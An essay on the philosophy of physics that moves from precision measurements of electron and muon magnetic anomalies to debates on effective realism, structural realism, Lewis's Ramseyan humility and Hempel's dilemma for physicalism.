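An electron acts as a tiny magnet. Its strength depends on a number g, which is exactly 2 in Paul Dirac's 1928 equation. In quantum field theory, the electron's interactions with short-lived particles around it raise g by about a tenth of one percent. Physicists call this fractional increase, (g − 2)/2, the anomaly. In 1948, Julian Schwinger calculated the largest part of it as α/2π, or about 0.00116, where α is a constant of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. More recent calculations add much smaller terms, one of which involves 12,672 Feynman diagrams.

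The table gives the latest values. The figures in brackets are the uncertainty in the last digits.

| Particle | Measured anomaly | Calculated anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | 0.00115965218059(13) | 0.00115965218023(9) |
| Muon | 0.001165920715(145) | 0.00116592033(62) |

The electron's g has been measured with an uncertainty of 0.13 parts in a trillion, which is like measuring the distance to the Sun to within 2 centimetres. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) gives the calculated value, reports that it differs from the measured one by 2.3 standard deviations, and describes this as good agreement.

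The comparison is less certain than the number of digits suggests because the calculation needs a measured value of α. According to *Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground* (2025), the two best values, from caesium and rubidium atoms, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. The table's calculated value fits the rubidium figure. With the caesium value, the prediction is about one part in a trillion too high instead of slightly too low. Gabrielse and Venanzoni therefore say only that theory and measurement agree to about 0.7 parts in a trillion.

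The muon's anomaly is harder to measure than the electron's but, in most models, about 43,000 times more sensitive to undiscovered particles. For some twenty years its measured value was higher than the calculated one, and by 2021 the gap had reached 4.2 standard deviations. Many physicists hoped this was the first sign of something missing from the Standard Model. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result from Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, which confirmed the earlier measurements with an uncertainty of 127 parts in a billion.

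But the prediction had changed. Its least certain part comes from particles that are subject to the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In 2020 theorists derived this contribution from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. In 2025 they instead calculated it on supercomputers by dividing space and time into a grid. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the two estimates as 6,931 and 7,132, in units of 10⁻¹¹. This rise of about 3% removed the discrepancy. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, report a newer calculation that combines the grid method with collision data from a range where the experiments agree. The resulting prediction differs from the measured value by only half a standard deviation.

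Theorists might have steered their calculations towards a number they already knew, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. In the 2024 calculation that the newer one builds on, Stokes and colleagues guarded against this by multiplying their data by unknown random numbers, which they removed only after finishing the analysis.

The muon puzzle isn't completely solved. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that older collision data disagree with both the new grid calculations and a recent collision experiment. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, say that physicists must resolve these disagreements before they can firmly compare the measurement with theory. Still, the discrepancy that looked for twenty years like a gap in the Standard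 Model now seems to come from faulty data used in the model's prediction.

These measurements can reveal some omissions as well as errors. Any particle that interacts with muons, known or unknown, changes the anomaly, so leaving one out makes the prediction wrong, as leaving out friction does in the model of a swing. But the effect shrinks with the square of the unknown particle's mass, and a particle that doesn't interact with muons has no effect. Close agreement between prediction and measurement therefore limits what could be missing, but doesn't show that the list of particles is complete.

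Physicists can also test the Standard Model by comparing matter with antimatter. The theory requires the electron and the positron to have exactly the same g. The best measurement of the positron's g, from 1987, is about 30 times less precise than the electron's. *One-positron quantum cyclotron could put the Standard Model to the test* (Johnston, 2026) reports on a new device that could measure the positron's g far more precisely.

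### What the Standard Model lacks

The Standard Model leaves out gravity, but this omission makes almost no difference at the energies of present experiments. Physicists can treat general relativity as an effective theory whose quantum corrections depend on the square of the ratio between the energy of an experiment and the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV. At 10,000 GeV, that square is about 10⁻³⁰, far too small to detect. Near the Planck energy, the corrections would be as large as the prediction, so the estimate would be useless.

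The Standard Model also has no particle that fits dark matter. Galaxies rotate and bend light as though they contained much more matter than anyone can see, and astronomers estimate there is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Most physicists expect to find new particles, as astronomers found Neptune. A minority suspect that the law of gravity is wrong at these scales, as Newton's law was for Mercury's orbit.

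The original Standard Model wrongly set the mass of neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with anything, to zero rather than leaving it unspecified. By the end of the 1990s, experiments had shown that neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel, which requires them to have mass. Physicists can add the masses to the theory in more than one way and don't yet know which is right, partly because they don't know whether a neutrino is its own antiparticle.

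None of this conflicts with the success of the electron calculation. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether physics accurately represents reality or is only our best approximation of it, with one citing the electron and the other dark matter.

### Effective realism

Some philosophers think effective theories solve a problem that earlier realists could not, which is how to identify in advance the parts of a theory that will last. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) credits Kyle Stanford with the objection that earlier attempts, such as those of Psillos and Kitcher, tend to work only in hindsight.

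Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that philosophers were wrong to dismiss effective field theories as unfit for a realist reading. Williams and Fraser propose using the renormalization group to decide what to believe. A future theory will probably keep claims that hold however one changes the physics above the cutoff, while realists should withhold belief in claims that depend on that physics. They would believe in air's pressure, viscosity and whirlpools, but not in its infinite divisibility. In particle physics, they would believe that protons contain quarks, but not that space is continuous at distances far too short for any experiment to probe. Fraser (2018) suggests that predicting which claims will survive is more manageable for one theory at a time than for science in general, which fits Norton's view.

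Fermi's theory supports this proposal. A physicist in 1960 could have rightly believed its decay rates at low energies while rightly doubting that the particles really met at a single point.

Laura Ruetsche objects in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) that the strategy only makes sceptical possibilities "retreat a level". The renormalization group compares theories within a certain collection of quantum field theories. If the next theory isn't in that collection, the calculation doesn't apply to it. Similarly, an astronomer in 1850 could have added small terms to Newton's law of gravity and found that the planets' orbits barely changed. That check would have covered many force laws, but not Einstein's theory, which kept the orbits nearly the same while replacing the force with curved spacetime.

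This is the problem of unconceived alternatives again, applied to collections of theories instead of single theories. An effective realist can correctly answer that any successor will have to reproduce the measurements physicists have already made. But a constructive empiricist would agree, and this gives no extra reason to believe in quarks. The better reason to believe in them is that different kinds of experiment have found them at energies well inside the range where the theory works.

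In *A Problem of Scale*, Ruetsche also questions how much the method explains. Most quantum field theories are not renormalizable, so it seems lucky that a renormalizable one describes the world. The usual answer is that nonrenormalizable interactions become negligible at low energies, but Ruetsche doubts that one step in this explanation supports as much as physicists think it does.

Sébastien Rivat's objection is about what "approximately true" means. In *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, Rivat (2020) argues that effective theories throughout physics have limits built into their structure. An earlier abstract by Rivat concludes that infinite idealizations are "not even close to being accurate". For example, a continuous fluid has infinitely many parts, but a litre of air has a finite number of molecules. No finite number is close to infinity, so a realist can't defend treating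 air as a continuous fluid by calling that description approximately true.

Rivat suggests tying truth to a scale instead. "Air is continuous" is false, but a version limited to scales above a thousandth of a millimetre can be true if it means that averages over regions of that size vary smoothly. A cube of air that wide contains about 25 million molecules, and random motion changes this number by only about 0.02%. This seems a good way to state what the Navier–Stokes equations get right. It also means giving up the idea that their success supports a picture of what air is at every scale.

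### The measurement problem

Effective realists have to say what their theories describe, but physicists don't agree on what quantum theory describes. Fraser mostly sets this difficulty aside. Hoefer's realism includes chemistry but leaves out quantum theory because of this difficulty.

An electron has a property called spin, and a device that measures it along a chosen direction always gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of the two states that physicists write as

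a(up) + b(down),

where the numbers a and b fix the probability of each result. Quantum theory's basic equation, the Schrödinger equation, also applies to the device. If it applies without exception, the measurement produces

a(up, pointer shows "up") + b(down, pointer shows "down").

This is a superposition of two pointer positions, but anyone who looks at the device sees only one. Textbooks handle this with a rule that the superposition "collapses" to a single result when somebody measures it, but they don't define what counts as a measurement. *Realistic from Far but Far from Realism* (Arroyo and de Ronde, 2022) quotes the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who calls the textbook theory "a very effective and accurate recipe" but denies that it is a precise physical theory.

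Maudlin states the problem as a conflict between three assumptions: the quantum state describes the system completely, it always follows a linear equation such as Schrödinger's, and measurements have definite results. At least one must be false. In David Bohm's theory the quantum state is incomplete because it leaves out the definite positions of particles. Collapse theories change the equation so that superpositions of large objects quickly disappear, and experiments could in principle detect this change. In the many-worlds interpretation every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe.

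These are very different accounts of what exists, yet for the spin measurement they give the same predictions, or very nearly the same. With Newton and Einstein, the predictions came together while the pictures stayed apart, but a later measurement could show which picture was better. Physicists may never be able to decide between Bohm's theory and many worlds in that way. The agreement between theory and experiment on the electron's anomaly doesn't help, since neither side disputes the figure. (Bohm's followers do have more work to do in extending their theory to quantum fields.)

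Hoefer's exclusion is reasonable if realism requires believing a particular account of what the quantum state is. It is harder to defend as a boundary between sciences, because chemists use quantum theory to explain why atoms bond. But they can know that a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, at an angle of about 104.5 degrees, without knowing which interpretation of quantum theory is right. Similarly, a neuroscientist can explain the nerve signals in a reflex by the movement of sodium and potassium ions across a membrane without choosing between Bohm's interpretation and many worlds.

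## Whether physics describes only structure

Physicists can calculate the strength of an electron's magnetism to about twelve digits without agreeing on what an electron is. Some philosophers think this is to be expected, because physics describes how things are related and how they behave, but not what they are in themselves. If they are right, physics could describe all of the world's structure correctly and still leave out the intrinsic nature of everything in it.

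The mathematician Henri Poincaré held a view like this at the start of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes his remark that old theories captured the "true relations" between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes". For example, physicists still accept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, though they have rejected his belief that heat is a substance.

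### Russell and Eddington on matter

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes only structure. Physicists learn everything they know about the world through somebody's experience, such as seeing a pointer move. Russell assumed that different experiences have different causes, and that the causes are related in the same pattern as the experiences. If a person hears three notes of rising pitch, the causes of those notes must also be ordered in some way. They are ordered by frequency, which is about 262, 294 and 330 vibrations a second for middle C and the next two white keys on a piano. But it doesn't follow that the vibrations are like the notes in any other way.

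Russell concluded that physics "does not tell us anything as to the intrinsic character" of matter (quoted in Landini 2017, *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*). The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman wrote in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that Russell's view allows us to know about unperceived things only what someone could tell a blind man about a picture.

Russell's assumption about matching patterns is too strong. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Since different causes can produce the same experience, the causes may have structure that the experience lacks. The argument therefore supports only the claim that the world has at least as much structure as our experience of it. Physicists look for the additional structure with instruments such as prisms, which make hidden differences visible.

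A description of structure can still be very informative. Newman thought that "matter consists of atoms" could be a purely structural claim, and he illustrated this with the London Underground. The best way to describe all its halls, passages and tunnels is to draw a plan of each station and then a map on which each station is a dot. In this sense the Underground "consists of atoms", which are its stations. Matter consists of atoms if it is organised in a similar way, whatever the atoms are like in themselves.

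The astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1939: "What sort of thing is it that I know? The answer is structure." He meant the kind of structure that mathematicians study in group theory. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. A square looks the same after a turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and two quarter turns make a half turn. Moving forward through the year by zero, one, two or three seasons follows the same pattern. A mathematician who knows only the pattern can't tell whether it comes from squares or seasons. Eddington thought physicists are in the same position, and they now classify elementary particles partly by using groups.

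### Fresnel's equation

In 1989 John Worrall revived the idea for a different purpose. He thought realists could accept both the miracle argument and the history of abandoned theories by believing only what a theory implies about structure. His main example was Fresnel's ether theory of light.

When light hits a sheet of glass, some of it bounces off and the rest bends as it enters. For light that vibrates in the plane containing both beams, Fresnel derived

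R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r).

I and R are the amplitudes (the sizes of the vibrations) of the incoming and reflected light. The incoming beam and the bent beam make angles i and r with a line perpendicular to the surface.

Suppose the light arrives through air at 30 degrees. Ordinary glass, with a refractive index of 1.5, bends it so that sin r = sin 30° / 1.5, which makes r 19.47 degrees. Then

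R/I = tan 10.53° / tan 49.47° = 0.186 / 1.170 = 0.159.

Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 2.5% of this light. When i is about 56.3 degrees, i and r add up to 90 degrees and the ratio falls to zero, so the glass reflects none of it. A photographer with a polarising filter can therefore best remove the reflection from a shop window at roughly that angle.

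For Fresnel, R and I measured how far the particles of an elastic solid moved, whereas in Maxwell's theory they measure the strength of an electric field. Maxwell still believed in an ether, but physicists gave it up after Einstein. The equation stayed the same and still gives 2.5%. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was completely wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. He also denied that the field approximates the ether in any clear sense.

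An antirealist can object that this equation can be checked with a protractor and a light meter, and that later theories had to reproduce it because it fits the measurements. Its survival may therefore show only that Fresnel described the observable behaviour of light correctly. According to Stemeroff (2022), a structural realist needs the surviving structure to mark a sense in which both theories "accurately represent the same reality". Otherwise, one could regard the structure as a mere convenience of scientific practice. Worrall can cite the bright spot that Arago found in a round object's shadow. This makes it less likely that Fresnel was just lucky, but it doesn't show that structure was the only thing he got right.

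Psillos thinks Fresnel got more than the structure of light right, and that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, which also fills space and carries light. Saatsi (2005) defends realism about properties that explain a theory's success and that very different things can share. An elastic solid and an electric field, for example, have little in common, but both can vibrate at right angles to the direction light travels. It isn't obvious whether vibrating this way is part of light's structure or its nature.

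Worrall conceded that the example was unusual. Old equations more often survive only as limiting cases of new ones, as Newton's do in relativity, and critics such as Kyle Stanford point out that some mathematical structure disappears altogether. But structure can also survive where there are no equations. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but chemists still agree with those who believed in it that burning, breathing and the way heated metals turn to powder are one kind of process, and that smelting ore reverses it.

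### Epistemic and ontic structural realism

In 1998 James Ladyman pointed out that Worrall's proposal could be a claim about knowledge or a claim about the world. Epistemic structural realism, as Frigg and Votsis (2011) define it, holds that structure is all we can know about the unobservable world. Ontic structural realism holds that structure is all there is, or at least what is fundamental. Its best-known defenders are Ladyman, Don Ross and Steven French. Ladyman and Ross summarize their view as "There are no things. Structure is all there is", though they call this a first approximation.

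Epistemic structural realism holds that physical things have an intrinsic nature that we can never know, while ontic structural realism holds that there is nothing to them beyond their relations to other things.

Epistemic structural realists differ about how much we can know. Some think we can know the properties of unobservable things, but not the individual things that have them. Others think we can know only the relations between these things. Russell held the even stricter view that we know only the pattern the relations form, not what the relations are.

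The case for ontic structural realism comes mostly from quantum theory, which describes relations unlike most everyday ones. Alice is taller than Bob because of the height each of them has. In a helium atom's lowest energy state, the two electrons have the same mass, charge and spread of possible positions. Their quantum state implies that their spins are opposite along any direction one chooses to measure, but it doesn't give either electron a definite spin for this relation to depend on. French and Ladyman infer that relations are at least as fundamental as the things they relate.

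The usual objection is that relations need something to relate, as a marriage needs two spouses. French accepts that there are no individual objects. Ladyman and Ross suggest that whatever stands in a relation may itself be a pattern of further relations, with no bottom level. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam keep the objects but say that all their properties are relations to other objects. Their version fits the helium atom best, because the atom still has two electrons. But the argument from helium depends on how one solves the measurement problem. In Bohm's theory each electron always has a definite position, so the two electrons differ in position.

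Van Fraassen also objects that structure alone doesn't distinguish the physical world from mathematics. A mathematical model of helium could have exactly the structure of the real gas, but only the gas can lift a balloon. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that the world is a mathematical structure. Ladyman and Ross don't, but they think nobody can explain what makes the world's structure physical.

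### Newman's objection

In 1928, Newman published the most influential objection to Russell. He used "the same structure" to mean an isomorphism, like the one between the family of three and the three books.

Suppose a theory describes three hidden objects and implies that the first causes the second, the second causes the third, and there are no other causal relations among them. If Russell is right that we know only structure, we aren't justified in calling the relation causation. We can say only that some relation or other holds from one object to a second and from the second to the third, and in no other case.

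Now take any three objects, such as a spoon, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower. In standard logic a relation between two things is just a set of ordered pairs, so anyone can define one by making a list:

spoon → Moon, Moon → Eiffel Tower.

This relation has exactly the structure that the theory requires. Three objects give nine ordered pairs, counting each object's pairing with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair. That makes 2⁹, or 512, possible relations. (*On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (Caulton and Butterfield, 2011) gives the general formula, which is 2 to the power N² for N objects.) Six of the 512 form a chain like the one above, one for each order of the objects.

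So the structural claim is true of any three objects. It would be false if there were only two, because two objects can't form a chain of three, so it implies only that there are at least three objects. A rival theory, on which each of the three is related to both of the others, would also be true of the spoon, the Moon and the tower, under another of the 512 relations. If physics described only structure in this sense, physicists could discover only how many things the unobservable world contains.

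Newman considered the reply that a relation made up from a list is "fictitious" and that only real relations should count. He imagined four events that scientists have named a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between a and each of the others, but not between any two of the events with Greek names. This relation is more than a list, but nobody would call it a discovery about nature. Russell would have to say that only "important" relations count. But if we know only which things two relations connect, we can't judge which relation is more important.

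In a letter to Newman in April 1928, Russell agreed that his statements had been "either false or trivial" and said he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed. Landini thinks Russell had a good answer to the objection as he understood it. Three objects in a line can have only one kind of order, so their number determines their structure. Infinitely many objects can have different kinds. For example, the whole numbers can be arranged as 1, 2, 3 and so on, or with all the odd numbers before all the even ones. This point about infinite collections is true, but it doesn't answer Newman's objection. Both orders exist among the same numbers, so it is still trivially true that some relation arranges them in a particular order.

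### Replies to Newman

Later philosophers restated the problem using a device invented by Frank Ramsey. A theory's Ramsey sentence keeps the words for observable things and replaces each theoretical term with "some property or relation". For example, "electrons in the tube make the screen glow" becomes "something in the tube makes the screen glow". William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that a consistent theory's Ramsey sentence is true whenever the theory's observable consequences are true and there are enough objects. Someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes hardly more than a constructive empiricist does.

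Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that the Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but argue that this is enough for a kind of realism. That realism would be very weak, because it would give no more reason to believe in ion channels than constructive empiricism does. Most other replies limit which relations count.

One option is to use relations that people know from experience. If the relation in the three-object theory must be "is larger than", the theory is false of the spoon, the Moon and the tower, because it allows only two such pairs and there are three. The Moon is larger than both the tower and the spoon, and the tower is larger than the spoon. The claim now has some content because it can be wrong. Russell eventually took this approach. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, quotes him as writing in 1948 that the relation ordering events in space-time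 must be "defined in terms derived from experience".

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that we know what it is for one unobservable thing to be larger than another or near it, which is more than knowing a pattern. Newman anticipated it and asked why Russell should rule out other nonstructural knowledge if he allowed direct knowledge of one relation. Demopoulos also doubts that the reply helps enough, arguing that the Ramsey sentence would still convey only the theory's observational content and the number of objects.

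Another option is to count only natural relations, such as gravitational attraction, and exclude arbitrary lists. But structure alone can't show which relations are natural. Deciding that takes the same judgement philosophers needed to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan" when they measured closeness to the truth.

Chakravartty (2016), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, prefers to identify structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. Charge, for example, disposes one electron to repel another. This account is close to what physicists actually study, and it excludes cases like the spoon and the Moon. But anyone who knows that charge produces repulsion knows something about charge itself as well as a pattern. Psillos goes further, saying that the nature and structure of a physical thing "form a continuum". The physicist Caticha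 (2014), in *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, also doubts that anyone can clearly separate the two.

Ontic structural realists say that Newman's problem doesn't arise for them because they deny that a relation is just a set of pairs. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* likewise argues that a structural realist can escape the objection by treating relations as more than lists. On Ladyman's view, structure includes facts about what would happen in other circumstances. Two electrons at half their present distance would repel each other four times as strongly, whereas moving a spoon would not change a list that includes it. This reply commits ontic structural realists to real necessities and possibilities in nature, which many empiricists reject.

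All these restrictions imply that physicists know more than pure structure. Pure structure is like a metro map without its key, which would fit any network with enough parts. The defensible version of Russell's view is that physics describes how things are arranged in space and time and how they affect one another and us. If "structure" covers all of this, the claim that physics describes only structure isn't trivial, and physics may still leave out intrinsic natures.

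### Lewis on the properties behind the roles

David Lewis argued in *Ramseyan Humility* (2009) that even a complete and true physics would leave us ignorant of the world's most basic properties. Physicists identify charge by its role. Things that have it attract or repel one another and curve in magnetic fields. Lewis granted that exactly one property plays this role in our world, and asked whether a different one could have played it.

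He thought so because he held that the same property could have obeyed different laws. The property that plays the role of charge might have played another role, and another property might have played the role of charge. Philosophers call this view quidditism. If two basic properties had swapped roles completely, every instrument would still give the same readings, since instruments respond only to what a property does. We therefore can't tell from any reading which of the two arrangements we live in.

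The written record of a chess game includes every move but not whether the pieces were wood or ivory. The record would be the same if the players had used a bottle cap as a knight. Someone could learn what the pieces were made of by looking at them, but any way of observing charge depends on what charge does.

The ignorance Lewis described is limited. We can know that charge exists, which things have it and how they will behave, but not which of the possible properties it is. Lewis didn't find this alarming, as nobody had promised that we could know everything. Frank Jackson is gloomier, saying that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world".

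A critic can object that the same argument would show that we don't know we aren't dreaming, since a world in which everything is a dream would look the same as ours, just as the world with swapped roles does. Most people think they do know they aren't dreaming. Lewis has a partial answer, because the dream would make most of our ordinary beliefs false, while the swap would leave nearly all of them true. Ignorance is easier to accept when none of our ordinary beliefs depend on what we don't know.

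A more radical reply is that no hidden natures exist. Sydney Shoemaker held that a property's nature consists entirely of its causal relations to other properties. On this view, anything that did everything charge does would be charge. Lewis's two worlds are then two descriptions of the same world, which has no hidden nature left to discover.

Müller (2020), in *Undecidability and unpredictability*, defends a similar attitude in physics, arguing that some questions that seem beyond our reach have no answer at all. Physicists once tried to find out the properties of the ether, and eventually concluded that it did not exist. In relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time has no answer until one chooses a frame of reference, though people had assumed that it did. Müller suggests that exactly where an electron is at a given moment may be the same sort of question. Müller also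 has sympathy for ontic structural realism.

These examples show that a natural question can lack an answer, but in both cases physicists had a theory that explained why. Relativity's equations predict how two moving observers will disagree about the timing of distant events. No theory gives a comparable reason why the question of what charge is in itself should have no answer.

Another worry is circularity. Suppose that charge is only a tendency to exert forces, that a force is only something that accelerates things with mass, and that mass is only a tendency to resist forces. Each is then defined by the others, like the words in an English dictionary, which is no help to someone who knows no English. In 1903 Russell objected to a similar account of numbers as nothing but places in a series, writing that if they were to be anything at all, they "must be intrinsically something". Shoemaker's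 defenders can fairly answer that circularity may make a word hard to learn but needn't stop a thing from existing. This still leaves Jackson's question of what stands in all these relations. Neither side has a decisive argument, and no experiment could settle the matter.

### Norton on finding the structure

In *Small-r realism*, Norton complains that the structure of a theory is very hard to identify in practice. Worrall located it in formulas, while others have defined it using set theory, graph theory, group theory or information theory. Ladyman and Ross say that Einstein's rules for space and time approach the structure of Newton's at low speeds. Norton replies that this limit removes the most distinctive novelty in Einstein's theory, which is that observers disagree about which events are simultaneous. If that disagreement is part of the structure, the structure changed a great deal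 from Newton's theory to Einstein's.

Norton and Jonathan Bain looked for a stable structure in theories of the electron, from J. J. Thomson's work in 1897 to the Standard Model. They found one in the electron's Hamiltonian, an expression for its energy from which physicists can derive its behaviour. The Hamiltonian changed little while ideas about the electron changed radically. But they could identify this structure only in hindsight. Thomson might have expected later physicists to revise his account, but he could not have known that this part would last.

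Norton also objects that structural realists disregard good evidence for the rest of a theory. Heinrich Hertz and Philipp Lenard thought that cathode rays, the glowing beams in vacuum tubes, were waves in the ether, but Thomson had strong evidence that they were streams of charged particles. Norton sees no reason why Thomson should have believed only in a structure that nobody could yet identify.

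This is a serious objection to Worrall, who wanted to use structure to identify the part of a theory that deserves belief. It is less serious for Russell, whose claim covers all of physics. Thomson's evidence came largely from how electric and magnetic fields bend the rays, which concerns what the rays do, so Russell could count Thomson's discovery as knowledge of structure. But then the restriction to structure is no real restriction, as the philosopher David Papineau says of structural realism. It excludes only claims about intrinsic natures, which Thomson's experiments didn't test.

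### An omission that better measurements can't fill

If physics does leave out intrinsic natures, its description of reality is incomplete. The equations for charge include no claim about what charge is in itself, so they can't be wrong about it. Fresnel's theory, by contrast, included a false claim about what light is. Physicists corrected it by dropping the ether, and they didn't need to put another substance in its place.

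Such an omission differs from an approximation, which scientists can improve step by step, as Bernoulli did when he corrected the pendulum formula. If physicists measured the electron's magnetism to ten more digits, they would know its behaviour more precisely but would be no closer to knowing its intrinsic nature. Similarly, a street map that leaves out hills gives no information about their heights, not even a rough estimate.

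"Accurately represented" has the opposite fault. It would be true of a physics with no false equations, even one with this gap, but most people who heard it would assume that nothing important was missing.

Ontic structural realists would say that physics has no gap here, because there are no intrinsic natures to leave out. If intrinsic natures do exist, the claim that structure is all there is would be false, but that is a philosophical claim and not one of the equations of physics. The success of physics doesn't show whether intrinsic natures exist. Nor does it favour Russellian monists, who think that consciousness is, or helps to make up, the intrinsic nature of matter, since they expect the same instrument readings as everyone else.

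## What physicalism claims if physics is incomplete

If electrons have an intrinsic nature that physics leaves out, whether physicalism is false depends on whether that nature counts as physical. The obvious rule is that physical things are the things physics describes, but physicists are still revising their descriptions.

### Hempel's dilemma

Carl Hempel asked physicalists which physics they meant. They can't mean eighteenth-century physics, which included caloric, a heat fluid that doesn't exist, and present physics will probably change as well. In 1985 Geoffrey Hellman stated the problem in the form now called Hempel's dilemma. He wrote that current physics is "incomplete (even in its ontology) as well as inaccurate (in its laws)", where its ontology is the set of things it includes. A physicalism based on current physics is therefore probably false. A physicalism based on some future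 physics has no settled content, because nobody knows what that physics will contain.

Hellman's two complaints are that current physics leaves things out and gets things wrong. The omissions are the more serious problem for physicalism, as the philosopher Daniel Stoljar explains in *Hempel's Dilemma*. Physicalists don't need physics to list every property, as long as the listed properties determine the rest. But the properties on the current list wouldn't determine a new basic property, so if dark matter has one, physicalism based on current physics is false. A slightly wrong figure for the electron's mass wouldn't make it false, because electrons would still be on the list.

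Stoljar illustrates the problem with defining physicalism by a future physics. He imagines that physicists finish their work in 3027 with a theory of three basic properties, F, G and H. Physicalism would then be the claim that F, G and H fix everything else. Nobody today knows what these properties are, so nobody can give reasons for or against the claim. One of them might even be a kind of feeling. Everything would then count as "physical", but most physicalists would say that their view had turned out to be wrong.

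Firt, Hemmo and Shenker, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, argue that dualists, who think the mind is something over and above the physical, face the same problem, because any theory about what lies beneath our experience may change. *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* (2024) replies that the dilemma has two versions. One relies on the general record of abandoned theories and threatens every theory about what lies beneath our experience. The other relies on particular unsolved problems in present physics and challenges only physicalists. That seems right, since the lack of a quantum theory of gravity is a reason to doubt that the physicists' list is complete, but not that minds are distinct from matter.

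### Staying with current physics

Most physicalists who discuss the dilemma define the physical by a future physics. David Lewis hoped that this physics would be "not too different from present-day physics", which would give physicalism some content now. Ney thinks that hope is unreasonable because the open questions about dark matter and gravity are too large.

Andrew Melnyk is the main exception. He argues that physicalists who claim the support of present science need a view whose content they can work out today, so they have to define "physical" by current physics. He accepts that the resulting view may well be false. In a 1997 paper he proposed that physicalists treat it as scientists treat a theory they expect to revise. They would think it more likely than its actual rivals, such as dualism, but not necessarily more likely than not. "Physicalism is false" doesn't count as a rival,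 because it gives no account of what exists instead.

Melnyk thus defends physicalism as the best available view, which exposes it to the bad-lot problem. Suppose physicalism has a 20% chance of being true and its known rivals have a combined 10% chance. Physicalism is then the most probable known view, but there is a 70% chance that the truth is something nobody has formulated. It is hard to see why anyone should conclude from this that pain is physical.

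Melnyk's defenders can answer that physicalism might be false only because of things like dark matter, which have nothing to do with pain. Bokulich (2011) defends a similar view in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, arguing that mental processes lie safely within the domains that current physics already covers well, so future physics will be irrelevant to the mind. This reply gives up the claim that current physics covers everything but keeps the claim that it covers minds. It also makes physicalism depend on how well physicists understand what the brain is made of.

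In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel’s dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) tries to avoid choosing between current and future physics. The proposal is that sciences such as psychology depend on both, roughly in the sense that any observable difference detectable with psychology is also detectable with physics. The thesis has content now and allows for later changes in physics. But it concerns what theories imply about observations, so a dualist who thinks every change in feeling comes with a change in the brain could apparently accept it.

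### Stoljar on theories and objects

Stoljar rejects the dilemma's assumption that "physical" must mean either "in current physics" or "in ideal physics". In the Middle Ages, Jean Buridan explained a thrown stone's flight by its impetus, a power that the thrower gives it and that air resistance and the stone's weight gradually use up. Nothing has impetus, so a true physics wouldn't include it. But a world where stones did have impetus would be no less physical than ours. A property also doesn't need a theory about it to be physical. If Neanderthals had replaced modern humans and never developed science, no theory would mention mass, but mass would still be physical.

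A definition therefore has to appeal to a kind of theory rather than to the physics of a particular date. This resolves the dilemma as Hellman stated it, but raises the question of what makes a theory physical. Stoljar calls that question exceedingly difficult and sets it aside. Some philosophers answer that physical theories of any date use only logical, mathematical and causal terms. Stoljar objects that physicists also talk about mass and protons, which those terms may not be able to capture.

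Stoljar's article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two definitions of a physical property. On the theory-based conception, it is the sort of property that physical theory describes. On the object-based conception, it is the sort that typical physical objects, such as rocks and planets, and their parts have. If electrons have an intrinsic nature that no physical theory describes, that nature is physical on the object-based conception, because electrons are parts of rocks, but not on the theory-based one.

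The object-based conception makes physicalism much easier to defend against the charge that physics leaves something out, perhaps too easy. If every electron in a rock had a faint feeling, that feeling would count as physical because it would be a property of the rock's parts, but few physicalists would welcome that result. Stoljar compares the conception to defining red as the colour of blood. That definition assumes that blood isn't green, and people could discover that it is. Similarly, the object-based conception assumes that rocks are roughly what we take them to be.

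### Ney's physicalist attitude

Ney's *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008) treats physicalism as an oath to decide what exists solely according to current physics, rather than as a claim. An oath can't be false, so the first half of the dilemma no longer applies, and people can follow this oath because current physics already exists.

Ney later divided the attitude into three parts. Physicalists accept the things that the best current physical theories include and use them in their own work. They don't accept things that they think current physics won't explain. They also expect physics to become a better guide in the near future. Ney justifies this attitude on the grounds that physics explains more phenomena than any other science, explains what things consist of at a deeper level, and gives more precise explanations. Ney doesn't infer that a physicist can explain a recession better than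 an economist.

This is close to saying that physics best approximates reality, although Ney ranks sciences by their explanations rather than their closeness to the truth. For a research programme, "the best we have" is enough. For example, a chemist can use quantum theory to explain a bond without waiting for a theory of quantum gravity.

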